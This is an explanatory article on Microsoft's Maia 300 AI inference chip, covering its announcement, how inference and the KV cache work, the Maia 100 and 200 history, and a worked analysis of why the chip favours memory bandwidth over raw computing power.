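# Microsoft's Maia 300 AI chip: design, performance claims and what it means for Nvidia

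## What did Microsoft announce, and what does an inference chip do?

Maia 300 is a chip that Microsoft designed to run AI models in the data centres of Azure, its cloud business. It is the third generation of a family that began with Maia 100. Microsoft unveiled it on 12 October 2026 in San Jose, California, at the Global Summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware. Production deployments are due to begin in 2027.

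Satya Nadella, the chief executive, posted the plan on X that day, calling it the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon", according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, wrote the launch announcement on the corporate blog. In a separate post the same day, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (2026), Rani Borkar, president of Azure hardware systems and infrastructure, and fellow executive Saurabh Dighe described the chip's design. The post's lead photograph has the file name "Maia-300-prototype-chip", so the chip pictured was evidently a prototype, which fits a production date in the following year.

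Along with the chip, Microsoft announced that from 2027 it intends to install Maia chips on a multi-gigawatt scale and make them the "primary AI inference system" for its own products and services, a phrase from a Yahoo Finance report carried by Slashdot (*Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip*, 2026). Inference is the work of running a trained model to answer requests. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a typical nuclear reactor (Peddie, *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, 2026), so the planned data centres would draw as much power as several reactors supply.

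That commitment appears to cover the Maia family, not Maia 300 alone. In the Yahoo Finance account, the new chip joins Maia 100 and Maia 200 in the multi-gigawatt deployments, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) also refers to the accelerator family. Guthrie's own post, quoted by McCallion (2026) in *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*, describes the "multigenerational Azure Maia program" as a foundation of Microsoft's AI infrastructure. The exception is a Reuters story, The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), which attaches the multi-gigawatt rollout to Maia 300 and puts the number of chips at potentially more than a million in 2027. If the commitment does cover the family, as most of these sources suggest, Maia 200 chips count towards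 the gigawatts too.

"Primary" is also a loose term. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon*, takes it to mean that Maia will handle most of the AI work behind Microsoft's products, including its AI assistant, Copilot. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, adds that this will happen "over time". Microsoft did not say what share Maia would handle, whether in requests, computing power or money, and it named no outside customers, as Peddie notes. It expects Maia to produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which it did not identify. That figure is easier to understand if you know what happens inside a data centre when somebody asks a chatbot a question.

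### One request, step by step

A company trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the model can start answering questions, which is called inference. Every question requires inference again, so its cost rises with use.

When a user pastes a 30-page contract into a chatbot and asks about the notice period, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. English averages about four tokens for every three words, so a 15,000-word contract becomes about 20,000 tokens.

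Next, the model processes the whole prompt in a phase called prefill. All 20,000 tokens go through the model's layers together, or in a few large chunks, and each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a token by the layer's own weights. Each layer also computes two short lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter to a later one, and the values hold the information that the later token takes from them. This is how the model connects the word "notice" in the user's question to the right clause of the contract, thousands of tokens earlier.

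Prefill produces the first token of the reply, and decode produces the rest, one at a time. In each round of decode, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software picks one, and that token becomes the input to the next round. A 200-token reply therefore takes about 200 rounds. In the basic procedure, these rounds cannot run in parallel because each one needs the previous round's token.

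Every round also needs the keys and values of everything that came earlier. Without some store of them, the system would have to repeat the work on the entire contract for each new word of the answer. So it keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), and the cache grows with each token of the prompt and of the reply. Its size follows from the design of the model:

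bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The formula includes the 2 because the system stores both a key and a value. "Heads" are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. For a model with 80 layers, 8 such heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the formula gives about 328,000 bytes per token. The contract's cache then takes up 6.6 gigabytes. A hundred users with contracts of that length would need about 655 gigabytes for their caches alone, more than twice the 288 gigabytes of main memory on one Maia 300.

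Prefill and decode tend to be limited by different parts of a chip. In prefill, the chip reads each weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so speed tends to depend on how fast the chip does arithmetic. In decode, it reads the same weight but applies it to only one token of that conversation. Reading the weight takes longer than multiplying by it, so the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait. Operators reduce this problem by decoding for many users in one batch, so that a single reading of the weights serves all of them. Batching does little to reduce the time spent reading KV caches, because each conversation has its own and the chip must read every one.

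Microsoft intends Maia 300 for jobs that depend heavily on memory. Peddie lists reasoning over long documents or conversations, chats that need quick replies, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Longer text requires a bigger cache. An agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one task, and each call requires another round of prefill and decode.

Because the two phases have different requirements, Microsoft plans to run them on separate groups of Maia 300 chips and size each group to the service. A service that handles long documents gets more chips for prefill, and a chat service gets more for decode. The drawback is that the KV cache has to move from the prefill group to the decode group before the reply can continue.

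### The parts of an inference chip

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is nearly all multiplication and addition. The central processor of an ordinary server has a few dozen to a few hundred cores, each able to run any kind of program. An accelerator is much less flexible but has thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation at once. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Chip makers first developed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which, like running a neural network, requires repeating one small calculation many times. Maia 300 is an accelerator but not a GPU, because Microsoft designed it for inference and its design does not derive from graphics chips.

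An accelerator also needs memory for the model's weights and KV cache. The fastest kind is SRAM, which sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. It also takes up the most space. A bit of SRAM usually takes six transistors, so an accelerator of ordinary size has room for a few hundred megabytes at most. A large model needs hundreds of times more, so most of the data goes into high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, with a thousand or more data lines running to each stack. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between memory and processor in a second. Maia 300 has eight stacks of HBM4, the generation after the HBM3E in its predecessor.

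Moving data between these places takes time and electricity, and much of an inference chip's design is meant to avoid it. Deutscher reports that Maia 300 keeps data in SRAM where it can and, where it has to use HBM, sends the data to a nearby stack instead of one at the far end of the chip. The previous generation was also designed to keep data close. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* credits that chip's SRAM, among other features, with keeping more of a model nearby, so that fewer chips can run it.

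Another way to move less data is to write each number with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 100 gigabytes at 8 bits and 50 at 4. Decode speed is limited mainly by how fast the chip can read weights from memory, so halving their size can nearly double the speed. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip.

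Four-bit numbers are less precise because four bits can represent only 16 different values. Rounding every weight to the same 16 values would ruin most models. The MXFP4 format, which Maia 300 supports, avoids this by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so that blocks of very small weights and blocks of large ones can both use the full range. In the standard version of the format, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale, which raises the average storage to 4.25 bits per number. Some rounding error remains, and engineers have to check that a given model tolerates it. Microsoft hopes to support larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous users on the same supply of power, as Borkar and Dighe explain.

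Maia 300 is made of chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon joined in a package that works as a single chip. A flaw in the silicon spoils one chiplet instead of the entire processor, and the designer can choose a different manufacturing process for each job. According to The Express Tribune, the main computing chiplets use the 2-nanometre technology of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while chiplets for tasks such as moving data off the processor use a cheaper 3-nanometre process.

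### Why design a chip and not sell it?

Microsoft does not sell its Maia chips. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* reports that anyone who wants to use the previous generation has to rent it through Azure. Because the chips bring in no sales, they have to pay for themselves by lowering the cost of each token Microsoft's services produce.

A cloud company that designs its own chip saves money partly by avoiding the designer's profit included in the price of a GPU. It still has to pay for the design work, which costs about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million. Only a company with an enormous amount of inference to run can spread that cost over enough chips, so the multi-gigawatt plan is as important to the economics as any feature of the chip.

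Microsoft puts more weight on fitting the chip to its workload. It knows which services its chips will run and can change the software along with the hardware, whereas a firm that sells accelerators must satisfy many customers with different models and software. When it launched Maia 200 in January, Microsoft (2026) argued that having chips, AI models and applications in one company gave it a competitive advantage. In *Maia 200* (2026), it also promised steady gains in performance per dollar and per watt from the same approach. Microsoft is promoting its own cloud, but the reasoning is sound enough, because a designer who knows the workload can leave out features the workload does not use.

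At the launch of Maia 100, Guthrie also gave a more diverse supply chain as one reason for the programme, along with performance and customer choice (Data Center Frontier, *Microsoft Unveils Custom-Designed Data Center AI Chips, Racks and Liquid Cooling*). Making Maia the main hardware for Microsoft's products could reduce the company's reliance on Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026).

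Microsoft can use Maia without giving up GPUs, and it has not proposed to give them up. In a technical post on Maia 200, it argued for a mix of hardware because AI services have different needs. An interactive assistant needs fast replies, while bulk document summarisation needs the most output for a given cost. Tailoring a chip closely to its owner's current workload also carries a risk that GPU buyers largely avoid, because hardware takes years to design and models change faster than that. If the next generation of models needs something that Maia lacks, Microsoft has no other customers to sell the chips to.

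## How did Microsoft get from Maia 100 to Maia 300?

Microsoft had this problem with its first chip. It developed Maia 100 in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and originally designed it for image processing, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell*, a summary of an investigation by the technology news site The Information. By the time Microsoft announced the chip in November 2023, the most important work was running large language models. Patel and Xie (2023), in *Microsoft Infrastructure*, noted that Microsoft was the last of the four big American hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres) to unveil an AI accelerator, after Amazon, Google and Meta.

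### Maia 100

Microsoft engineers Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) gave a different account of the chip's purpose in *Inside Maia 100*, presented at the 2024 Hot Chips processor conference. They said it was designed specifically to run OpenAI's models in Azure. Each account could be true of a different stage of the project. Their diagram of the chip includes an image decoder, which fits the older purpose, though a language model that accepts pictures could use one too.

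Maia 100 has 64 small processing blocks, called tiles, in 16 clusters. Each tile contains a unit for multiplying matrices, a more flexible unit for other arithmetic, some SRAM and a control processor. The chip has about 500 megabytes of SRAM, which is a lot, but only 64 gigabytes of main memory. A model with 100 billion weights at 8 bits each would need at least two chips just to hold the weights. The main memory was HBM2E, already an old type by then. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024) describes this as an advantage, since Microsoft did not have to compete with Nvidia and AMD for the newest memory.

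Microsoft's most unusual decision was its choice of number formats for Maia 100, which runs fastest in the 6-bit MX6 and the 9-bit MX9. In both, blocks of numbers share a scale, much as they do in MXFP4. In a 2024 post, Microsoft called MX an industry standard and Maia 100 its first implementation, and it had published a specification through the Open Compute Project with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm. But NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* calls MX6 and MX9 proprietary. The research firm has the better case on these two formats, because the published standard has 4-, 6- and 8-bit formats but no 9-bit one, and Nvidia's GPUs do not run MX9.

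Few people outside Microsoft ever used Maia 100. A slide deck by Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, labels it "Internal" in a list where all the other accelerators are GPUs for customers (Russinovich, in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*). In June 2025, more than a year and a half after the chip was announced, Microsoft was reportedly still only testing it internally, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot ran on it.

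Microsoft gained some experience from Maia 100. Xu and Ramakrishnan list building up the software and introducing liquid cooling among the aims of the first generation. Microsoft put a cabinet it called a "sidekick" beside each rack to circulate liquid in a closed loop, so that the racks could go into existing data centres.

### The delay to Braga

Microsoft designed the second chip, code-named Braga, for inference. It made that choice in 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models existed, according to the episode notes for Semi Doped's *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200* (2026). Dighe said in the interview that a chip also meant for training would have looked very different and drawn more power. Microsoft had also planned a separate training chip but cancelled it in early 2024, The Decoder reports.

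HotHardware puts Braga's original date in mid-2025. That June, Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) relayed The Information's finding that mass production would slip by at least six months, into 2026. Three people involved in the work told The Information they expected Braga to fall well short of Blackwell, the GPU generation Nvidia released in late 2024. The fuller version of the Reuters story, by Deborah Sophia, attributes the delay to unanticipated design changes, staffing constraints and high turnover, and says Microsoft did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

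According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft added features at OpenAI's request, and the changed design became unstable in simulation. Chip designers simulate a processor for months before they pay a factory to make it, because a mistake in finished silicon can delay the chip by most of a year. Managers still kept the original deadline for freezing the design. The pressure on the engineers grew, and a wave of them resigned. HotHardware also mentions the simulations and the changes OpenAI requested, but all these accounts rely on the same article, which cites unnamed sources.

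That article, The Information's *Microsoft's AI Chip Effort Falls Behind*, treated the delay as a case of the general difficulty with specialised chips. The OpenAI episode is a good example, because OpenAI changed its mind about what it needed while engineers were still designing the chip for its models. Microsoft could either refuse the changes and risk an outdated chip, or accept them and lose time.

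The delay also put later chips in doubt. Microsoft had planned to launch Braga in 2025, an improved version called Braga-R in 2026 and a new design called Clea in 2027. The Information identified Clea as Maia 300 and did not expect Microsoft to compete with Nvidia on performance per watt before then. A week later, reports described a stopgap for 2027, probably to be named Maia 280, that would join two Braga chips (TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Eyes 2027 Interim AI Chip Amid In-House Design Delays* (2025)). Microsoft eventually announced Maia 300 as the direct successor to Maia 200. Its 2027 deployment date matches Clea's original date, but it is unclear how much of the original Clea design it keeps.

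### Maia 200

Microsoft launched Braga as Maia 200 on 26 January 2026. The table compares it with Maia 100. The figures for Maia 200 are Microsoft's, and those for Maia 100 come from Xu and Ramakrishnan, except the transistor count and cluster size, which come from NAND Research.

| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 5 nm | 3 nm |
| Transistors | 105 billion | over 140 billion |
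| Main memory | 64 GB HBM2E | 216 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 7 TB/s |
| SRAM | about 500 MB | 272 MB |
| Peak arithmetic, in petaflops or the equivalent | 3 (6-bit), 1.5 (9-bit) | about 10 (FP4), about 5 (FP8) |
| Network bandwidth in each direction | 0.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s |
| Maximum design power | 700 W | 750 W |
| Largest cluster | 2,304 chips | 6,144 chips |

Main memory more than tripled and its bandwidth nearly quadrupled, while SRAM fell by almost half. NAND Research interprets this as a choice to favour main memory, and warns that having less SRAM for more cores could slow some workloads. Microsoft's engineers try to make up for this by controlling exactly what the SRAM holds. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) explains that software can keep frequently used data there, such as keys and values during attention (the step in which the model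 relates each token to earlier ones). The chip can also read a block of data from main memory once and send it to several clusters.

Maia 200 replaced MX6 and MX9 with the more widely used FP8, FP6 and FP4. It can also mix formats, for instance by multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs), which saves memory on the weights while keeping more precision in the activations. The chip is much slower at 16-bit work. Dighe and Levin put FP4 at eight times the speed of BF16, a common 16-bit format, which leaves BF16 at about 1.3 petaflops. NAND Research cautions that customers who need 16-bit precision may have to use more expensive GPUs.

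At launch, Microsoft claimed that Maia 200 had three times the FP4 performance of Amazon's Trainium 3 and more FP8 performance than Google's seventh-generation TPU, but it gave no comparison with Nvidia. An analyst at the chip site xpu.pub judged Maia 200's raw performance similar to that of Nvidia's Blackwell at much lower power (xpu.pub's *Microsoft Maia 200 Beats Blackwell’s Efficiency* (2026)). That is more favourable than The Information's sources had predicted, but the comparison is based on specifications, and two chips with similar peak speeds can perform very differently on a real model.

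Microsoft's main claim was 30% better performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today". It did not name that hardware. NAND Research objects that a comparison with Maia 100 would tell buyers little, since they could never rent one, and that a comparison with Nvidia systems would depend on prices Microsoft had not disclosed. The wording suggests recent GPUs, since Maia 100 was hardly the latest hardware in the fleet by 2026. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) repeated the 30% figure, again without naming the hardware. Buyers could use the figure only if they knew the model, the response speed and how Microsoft counts the cost of its own chips.

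Microsoft also said that AI models were running on the new silicon within days of the first packaged chips arriving, and that getting from first silicon to a working data-centre rack took less than half as long as in comparable programmes. Both claims are consistent with the reported delay, because the trouble reportedly came earlier, during design.

Microsoft installed the first Maia 200 chips in its US Central region near Des Moines, Iowa, and planned to add them next to its US West 3 region near Phoenix, Arizona. On its earnings call for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft said Maia 200 was live in both states. In July it said that deployment "continues to scale" and that the chip ran models from OpenAI and from Microsoft's own MAI team. Maia 200 therefore reached production, unlike Maia 100, though Microsoft did not give the number of chips on either call. Microsoft invited developers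 to try the chip's programming tools at launch, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported that it was unclear when Azure customers would be able to use servers with the chip.

### What the Hot Chips talk disclosed

Microsoft gave its most detailed account of Maia 200 at Hot Chips in August 2026, seven months after the launch. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covered the talk live. Microsoft calls the design "software-defined local access". Each computing unit works only on data in nearby memory, and software sets in advance when each block of data moves there.

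In a matrix multiplication, for example, a copying engine moves a block of weights from HBM into SRAM and then sets a semaphore, a hardware flag that signals that the data is ready. The matrix unit waits for the flag, multiplies, and sets its own flag to signal that another engine can move the result. Meanwhile, the copying engine fetches the next block. Each engine has its own instruction queue, so none has to wait for a central processor to direct every step.

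An ordinary processor uses a cache to hold copies of data it will probably need soon. This is convenient for programmers, but data missing from the cache causes delays that they can't easily predict. On Maia 200, the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) schedules the work before it begins, which makes the timing much more predictable.

Maia 100 already used much of the software-defined approach that Peddie credits Maia 200 with introducing, though the name may have been new with Maia 200. Xu and Ramakrishnan's slides from 2024 show instruction queues, semaphores and software-managed SRAM in Maia 100.

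The drawback is that engineers have to do extra work to tune each kernel (a small program for one operation, such as matrix multiplication) to the chip. Xu and Ramakrishnan reported that an efficient attention kernel for Maia 100 took hundreds of lines in Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI that leaves the details to a compiler, and thousands in Maia's own low-level language. Microsoft also offers both kinds of tool for Maia 200, so a team can start with Triton and rewrite only the kernels that need more speed.

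In measurements presented in the talk, Maia 200 came very close to its theoretical limit in matrix multiplication, whether that limit was set by memory bandwidth or arithmetic. Attention was much further from the peak, with a best result of 1.65 petaflops. ServeTheHome does not give the number format, but the result is higher than the chip's BF16 peak, so at least part of the work must have used numbers with fewer bits. If the format was FP8, attention reached about a third of the chip's FP8 peak.

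Some shortfall is normal because attention alternates matrix multiplication with softmax, a calculation that turns scores into proportions and runs on the slower vector units. Maia 200's software overlaps the two to keep both kinds of unit busy. According to Peddie, Maia 300 has new vector instructions for softmax, so Microsoft evidently saw room for improvement there.

Microsoft measured communication between chips at almost 1.3 TB/s when the chips combined their results into a total and shared it with every chip, and at 655 GB/s when every chip sent different data to every other. Microsoft's own tests of these single operations make the specifications more credible, but they don't measure the speed or cost of a whole model serving real users, which the 30% claim is about.

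### What Microsoft kept and what it dropped

Maia 300 still emphasises inference and still uses software to control how data moves, but Microsoft has replaced the single large die with chiplets. ServeTheHome reports that Maia 200's die measures 820 square millimetres, about the same as Maia 100's. According to NAND Research, current lithography machines can print at most 858 square millimetres at once, so a third single-die chip could hardly have been bigger. Chiplets avoid that limit, but they also mean that Maia 300's software has to keep data in nearby memory.

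Maia 300 returns to part of Microsoft's original approach to number formats by using blocks of numbers that share a scale. It uses MXFP4, which is part of the published standard, rather than the earlier proprietary formats, MX6 and MX9. NAND Research saw the end of MX6 and MX9 as an admission that proprietary formats put users off, whatever their technical merits. Peddie reports that Maia 300 also stores some numbers in less than 3 bits and converts them in hardware before calculating.

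All three generations use Ethernet. Most AI systems have a fast scale-up network, which lets a group of accelerators act as one machine, and a separate scale-out network between groups. Xu and Ramakrishnan's slides show a single Ethernet network doing both jobs for Maia 100, and Maia 200 kept the arrangement. Microsoft can buy ordinary Ethernet switches from several suppliers and add its own protocol, which spreads traffic over many paths and avoids congestion. Maia 200's network controller is on the chip, which saves the cost and power of a separate card, but NAND Research points out that Microsoft can upgrade the controller only when it makes a new chip.

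The wiring has changed more than the protocol. In Maia 200, direct links join each group of four chips without a switch. Dighe and Levin defended this choice in January, arguing that sending even local traffic through switches adds delay, uses more power and requires more cables. In Maia 300, direct links join only pairs of chips, and switches connect the rest of the rack.

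## Why did Microsoft favour memory bandwidth over raw computing power?

Maia 300 can read its main memory at 18 TB/s, about 2.6 times as fast as Maia 200, which reads at 7 TB/s. Peak computing power rises much less, by up to 36%.

Peddie's 36% gain in computing power most likely describes a single chip, although he mentions it while comparing racks and does not give a number format. A Maia 300 rack holds twice as many accelerators as a Maia 200 rack, so if the whole rack gained only 36%, each new chip would be about a third slower than the old one, which would be strange for a chip made with a newer process. *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain* (Amir, 2026) suggests that computing power fell, but if the 36% is per chip, it rose by far less than bandwidth did.

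The calculations below assume that the 36% applies to FP4, the format in which Microsoft states Maia 200's top speed. Maia 200 reaches 10.15 petaflops in FP4, so Maia 300 would reach about 13.8. Since the figure is "up to" 36%, the true FP4 speed could be lower but probably not higher.

Most of the extra bandwidth comes from the new type of memory. Maia 200 has six stacks of HBM3E, while Maia 300 has eight stacks of HBM4. The two extra stacks alone would increase bandwidth by a third. Each stack is also nearly twice as fast, mainly because HBM4 has 2,048 data pins per stack, compared with 1,024 for HBM3E. Both chips have 36 gigabytes per stack, so total capacity rises by only a third.

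For years, chip makers mostly increased computing power faster than memory bandwidth. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) of Google DeepMind calculate that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17 times. They expect the gap to keep growing. Microsoft increased computing power and bandwidth by similar factors between Maia 100 and Maia 200, but most of the improvement in Maia 300 is in memory.

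Microsoft engineers Dighe and Levin were already arguing for favouring memory bandwidth in January, when they wrote that moving data often limits inference more than peak arithmetic speed does. You can check their argument with simple division.

### Operations per byte

The arithmetic intensity of a job is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. Every chip also has a balance point, which engineers call the ridge point:

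balance point = peak operations per second ÷ bytes read per second

Memory bandwidth limits a job's speed when its intensity is below the balance point, because the arithmetic units finish early and wait for data. Above that point, the limit is how fast the units can calculate. In FP4, the balance point is about 1,450 operations per byte for Maia 200 and about 770 for Maia 300, so a job needs about half the intensity to keep Maia 300's arithmetic units fully busy as it does to keep Maia 200's busy.

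A chip's balance point depends on the number format, because chips do arithmetic more slowly on longer numbers. In an August 2026 paper, Microsoft put Maia 200's balance point at 674 in FP8 and 169 in BF16.

GPUs have much higher balance points than Maia 300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 13.5 petaflops in FP4 and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth for that Blackwell GPU, which gives a balance point of about 1,690. Its FP4 speed is almost the same as the figure assumed for Maia 300, but it has less than half the bandwidth. AMD's MI400 series has 40 petaflops and 19.6 TB/s, according to CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs*, so its balance point is about 2,040.

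Maia 300 is unusual because it has so little computing power for its memory bandwidth. AMD's chip has about the same bandwidth but nearly three times as much computing power. High bandwidth is normal for accelerators with HBM4, and Nvidia's Rubin also has eight stacks of it.

### A model with 40 billion weights

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 40 billion weights of 4 bits each, they take up 20 gigabytes, or about 6% more with MXFP4's shared scales, so the model fits on one chip.

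To produce a token for a single user, the chip has to read all 20 gigabytes, which takes 2.9 milliseconds at 7 TB/s and 1.1 milliseconds at 18 TB/s. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the token needs 80 billion operations. Maia 200 could do them in 7.9 microseconds and Maia 300 in 5.8. The arithmetic units would be idle for more than 99% of the time on either chip, so making them faster would barely reduce the time the user waits for each token.

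This job's intensity is 4 operations per byte (80 billion operations divided by 20 billion bytes), and both balance points are hundreds of times higher. On-chip SRAM can't help much, because Maia 200's 272 megabytes would hold little more than 1% of the weights.

When the chip batches requests from 100 users, it uses each weight 100 times per reading, which raises the intensity to 400. Each user gets tokens as quickly as before, and the chip produces 100 times as many in total. This works until the intensity reaches the balance point, at about 360 users for Maia 200 (1,450 ÷ 4) and about 190 for Maia 300.

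The table gives the highest possible output for different batch sizes, counting only the weights.

| Users at once | Maia 200, tokens per second | Maia 300, tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 900 | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 35,000 | 90,000 | 2.6 times |
| 250 | 87,500 | 172,000 | 2.0 times |
| 400 | 127,000 | 172,000 | 1.4 times |

With up to 190 users, Maia 300 benefits from its full bandwidth advantage over Maia 200. Beyond that, its output stops growing while Maia 200's continues to rise, and from about 360 users its lead is only its 36% advantage in arithmetic.

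The crossover comes at fewer users if the chip does its arithmetic in a longer format. On Maia 200, FP8 runs at half the speed of FP4, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations at FP8 speed lowers the crossover to about 180 users. If the same ratio holds on Maia 300, the crossover there falls to about 95.

On these figures alone, Microsoft's choice looks doubtful. A popular service has far more than 400 users at any moment, so it seems Microsoft could have given the chip more computing power and run bigger batches.

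### Why long conversations change the result

The answer is the KV cache, which users can't share as they share the weights.

Suppose the example model has 64 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 1 byte per number. The cache grows by about 131,000 bytes per token, so a user with the 20,000-token contract has a cache of 2.6 gigabytes. For 50 such users, the chip reads 131 gigabytes of cache and 20 gigabytes of weights in every round. Reading this data takes 21.6 milliseconds on Maia 200 and 8.4 milliseconds on Maia 300, while the arithmetic takes less than a millisecond on either chip.

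A bigger batch can't fix this, because each extra user adds another 2.6 gigabytes to read, so the intensity of attention stays about the same. If five attention heads share each set of keys and values, attention in this model performs around 10 operations per byte, far below even the BF16 balance point of Maia 200.

In this example, reading one user's cache takes as long as the arithmetic for that user's next token when the conversation reaches about 420 tokens on Maia 200, or 800 on Maia 300. In longer conversations, memory bandwidth remains the limit however large the batch. Eight hundred tokens is about 600 words, and a chatbot's hidden instructions alone may be longer than that.

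So the table describes short exchanges, such as sorting thousands of brief messages, better than it does a chat assistant or an agent. For Microsoft's target workloads, the gain during decode should be close to the full 2.6 times.

Response time is another reason for Microsoft to want bandwidth. Its August paper mentions targets of 20 to 30 milliseconds per token for services where someone is waiting. Maia 200 needs 31 milliseconds to read all 216 gigabytes of its memory, so an operator who filled it with weights and caches would miss even the 30-millisecond target. Maia 300 can read all 288 gigabytes of its memory in 16 milliseconds.

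With a target of 20 milliseconds, one Maia 200 could serve about 45 users with 20,000-token contracts, and one Maia 300 about 100. The number more than doubles, although memory capacity grew by only a third, because Maia 200 would have to leave much of its memory empty to meet the target. Maia 300 would fill its memory before reaching the time limit, so with contexts of this length, more bandwidth would make replies faster but would not make room for more users.

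The example also uses a dense model, and many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. These divide part of each layer into separate groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, has 256 experts and uses 8 of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. If the tokens spread evenly, each of the 256 handles one token in 32, so the batch has to be 32 times larger to give the same intensity. Maia 300 would then need about 6,000 users instead of 190. A large service can gather that many by spreading the experts over many chips, but the chips then have to send more data to each other.

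Microsoft already had a way to deal with surplus computing capacity on Maia 200. According to the August paper, the chip's computing and memory sections have separate clocks, so operators can slow the arithmetic units for decode while keeping the memory at full speed. This saves power, but Microsoft has still paid for the silicon. If most chips will run decode, it makes sense to build fewer arithmetic units, or at least add fewer new ones.

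### How much of the bandwidth can a model use?

All these times assume that the chip reads memory at its full rated speed, which Microsoft's own measurements suggest is optimistic. For the August paper, its engineers timed 6,143 matrix multiplications on Maia 200, in sizes that occur in AI inference. The chip reached up to 99.7% of its peak arithmetic rate in BF16 and 96% in FP8 when arithmetic was the limit, but at most 51% of its peak bandwidth in BF16 and 56% in FP8 when memory was the limit.

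The paper attributes the shortfall to the size of the matrices. The memory doesn't have time to reach full speed on small ones, and the chip passed half its peak bandwidth only when the inputs and outputs together exceeded about 119 megabytes. At 51 to 56% of peak bandwidth, Maia 200 would take 5.1 to 5.6 milliseconds to read the example model's weights, instead of 2.9. A complete model might do better than isolated multiplications because the chip can fetch the next layer's weights while it finishes the current one.

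The case for more bandwidth still holds if a chip uses only half of what it has, because memory is then even more of a bottleneck, and the batch has to be about twice as large before arithmetic becomes the limit. But the 2.6-fold gain depends on Maia 300 using the same share of its bandwidth as Maia 200. Eight faster stacks may be harder to use fully than six slower ones, especially when software has to place the data near the right chiplet.

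### Where the gain is smaller

Prefill benefits least from extra memory bandwidth. The example model needs 1.6 quadrillion operations to process the 20,000-token contract, excluding attention, and the chip could read the weights just once, which works out to 80,000 operations per byte. Splitting the contract into 512-token chunks lowers this to about 2,000 operations per byte, still well above either balance point. At peak speed, prefill would take 158 milliseconds on Maia 200 and 116 on Maia 300.

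Generating a 200-token reply for that one user would then take 646 milliseconds on Maia 200 and 251 on Maia 300. The whole request falls from about 800 milliseconds to about 370, making it 2.2 times as fast. For a yes-or-no answer, prefill would take up nearly all the time, and the request would be only about 1.4 times as fast. An agent that reads long files and writes short commands is closer to the yes-or-no case, unless the system can reuse a cache from an earlier call.

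Training also involves many calculations per byte read from memory, because the system processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. It usually needs longer number formats too.

Speculative decoding, a software technique for faster decoding, also needs spare arithmetic capacity. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which raises the arithmetic intensity much as extra users would. If the example model checks four tokens at a time, Maia 300 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 48 users with short conversations, and Maia 200 at about 90. The technique works well on Maia 300 up to its limit, but a chip with more arithmetic capacity could use it for larger batches.

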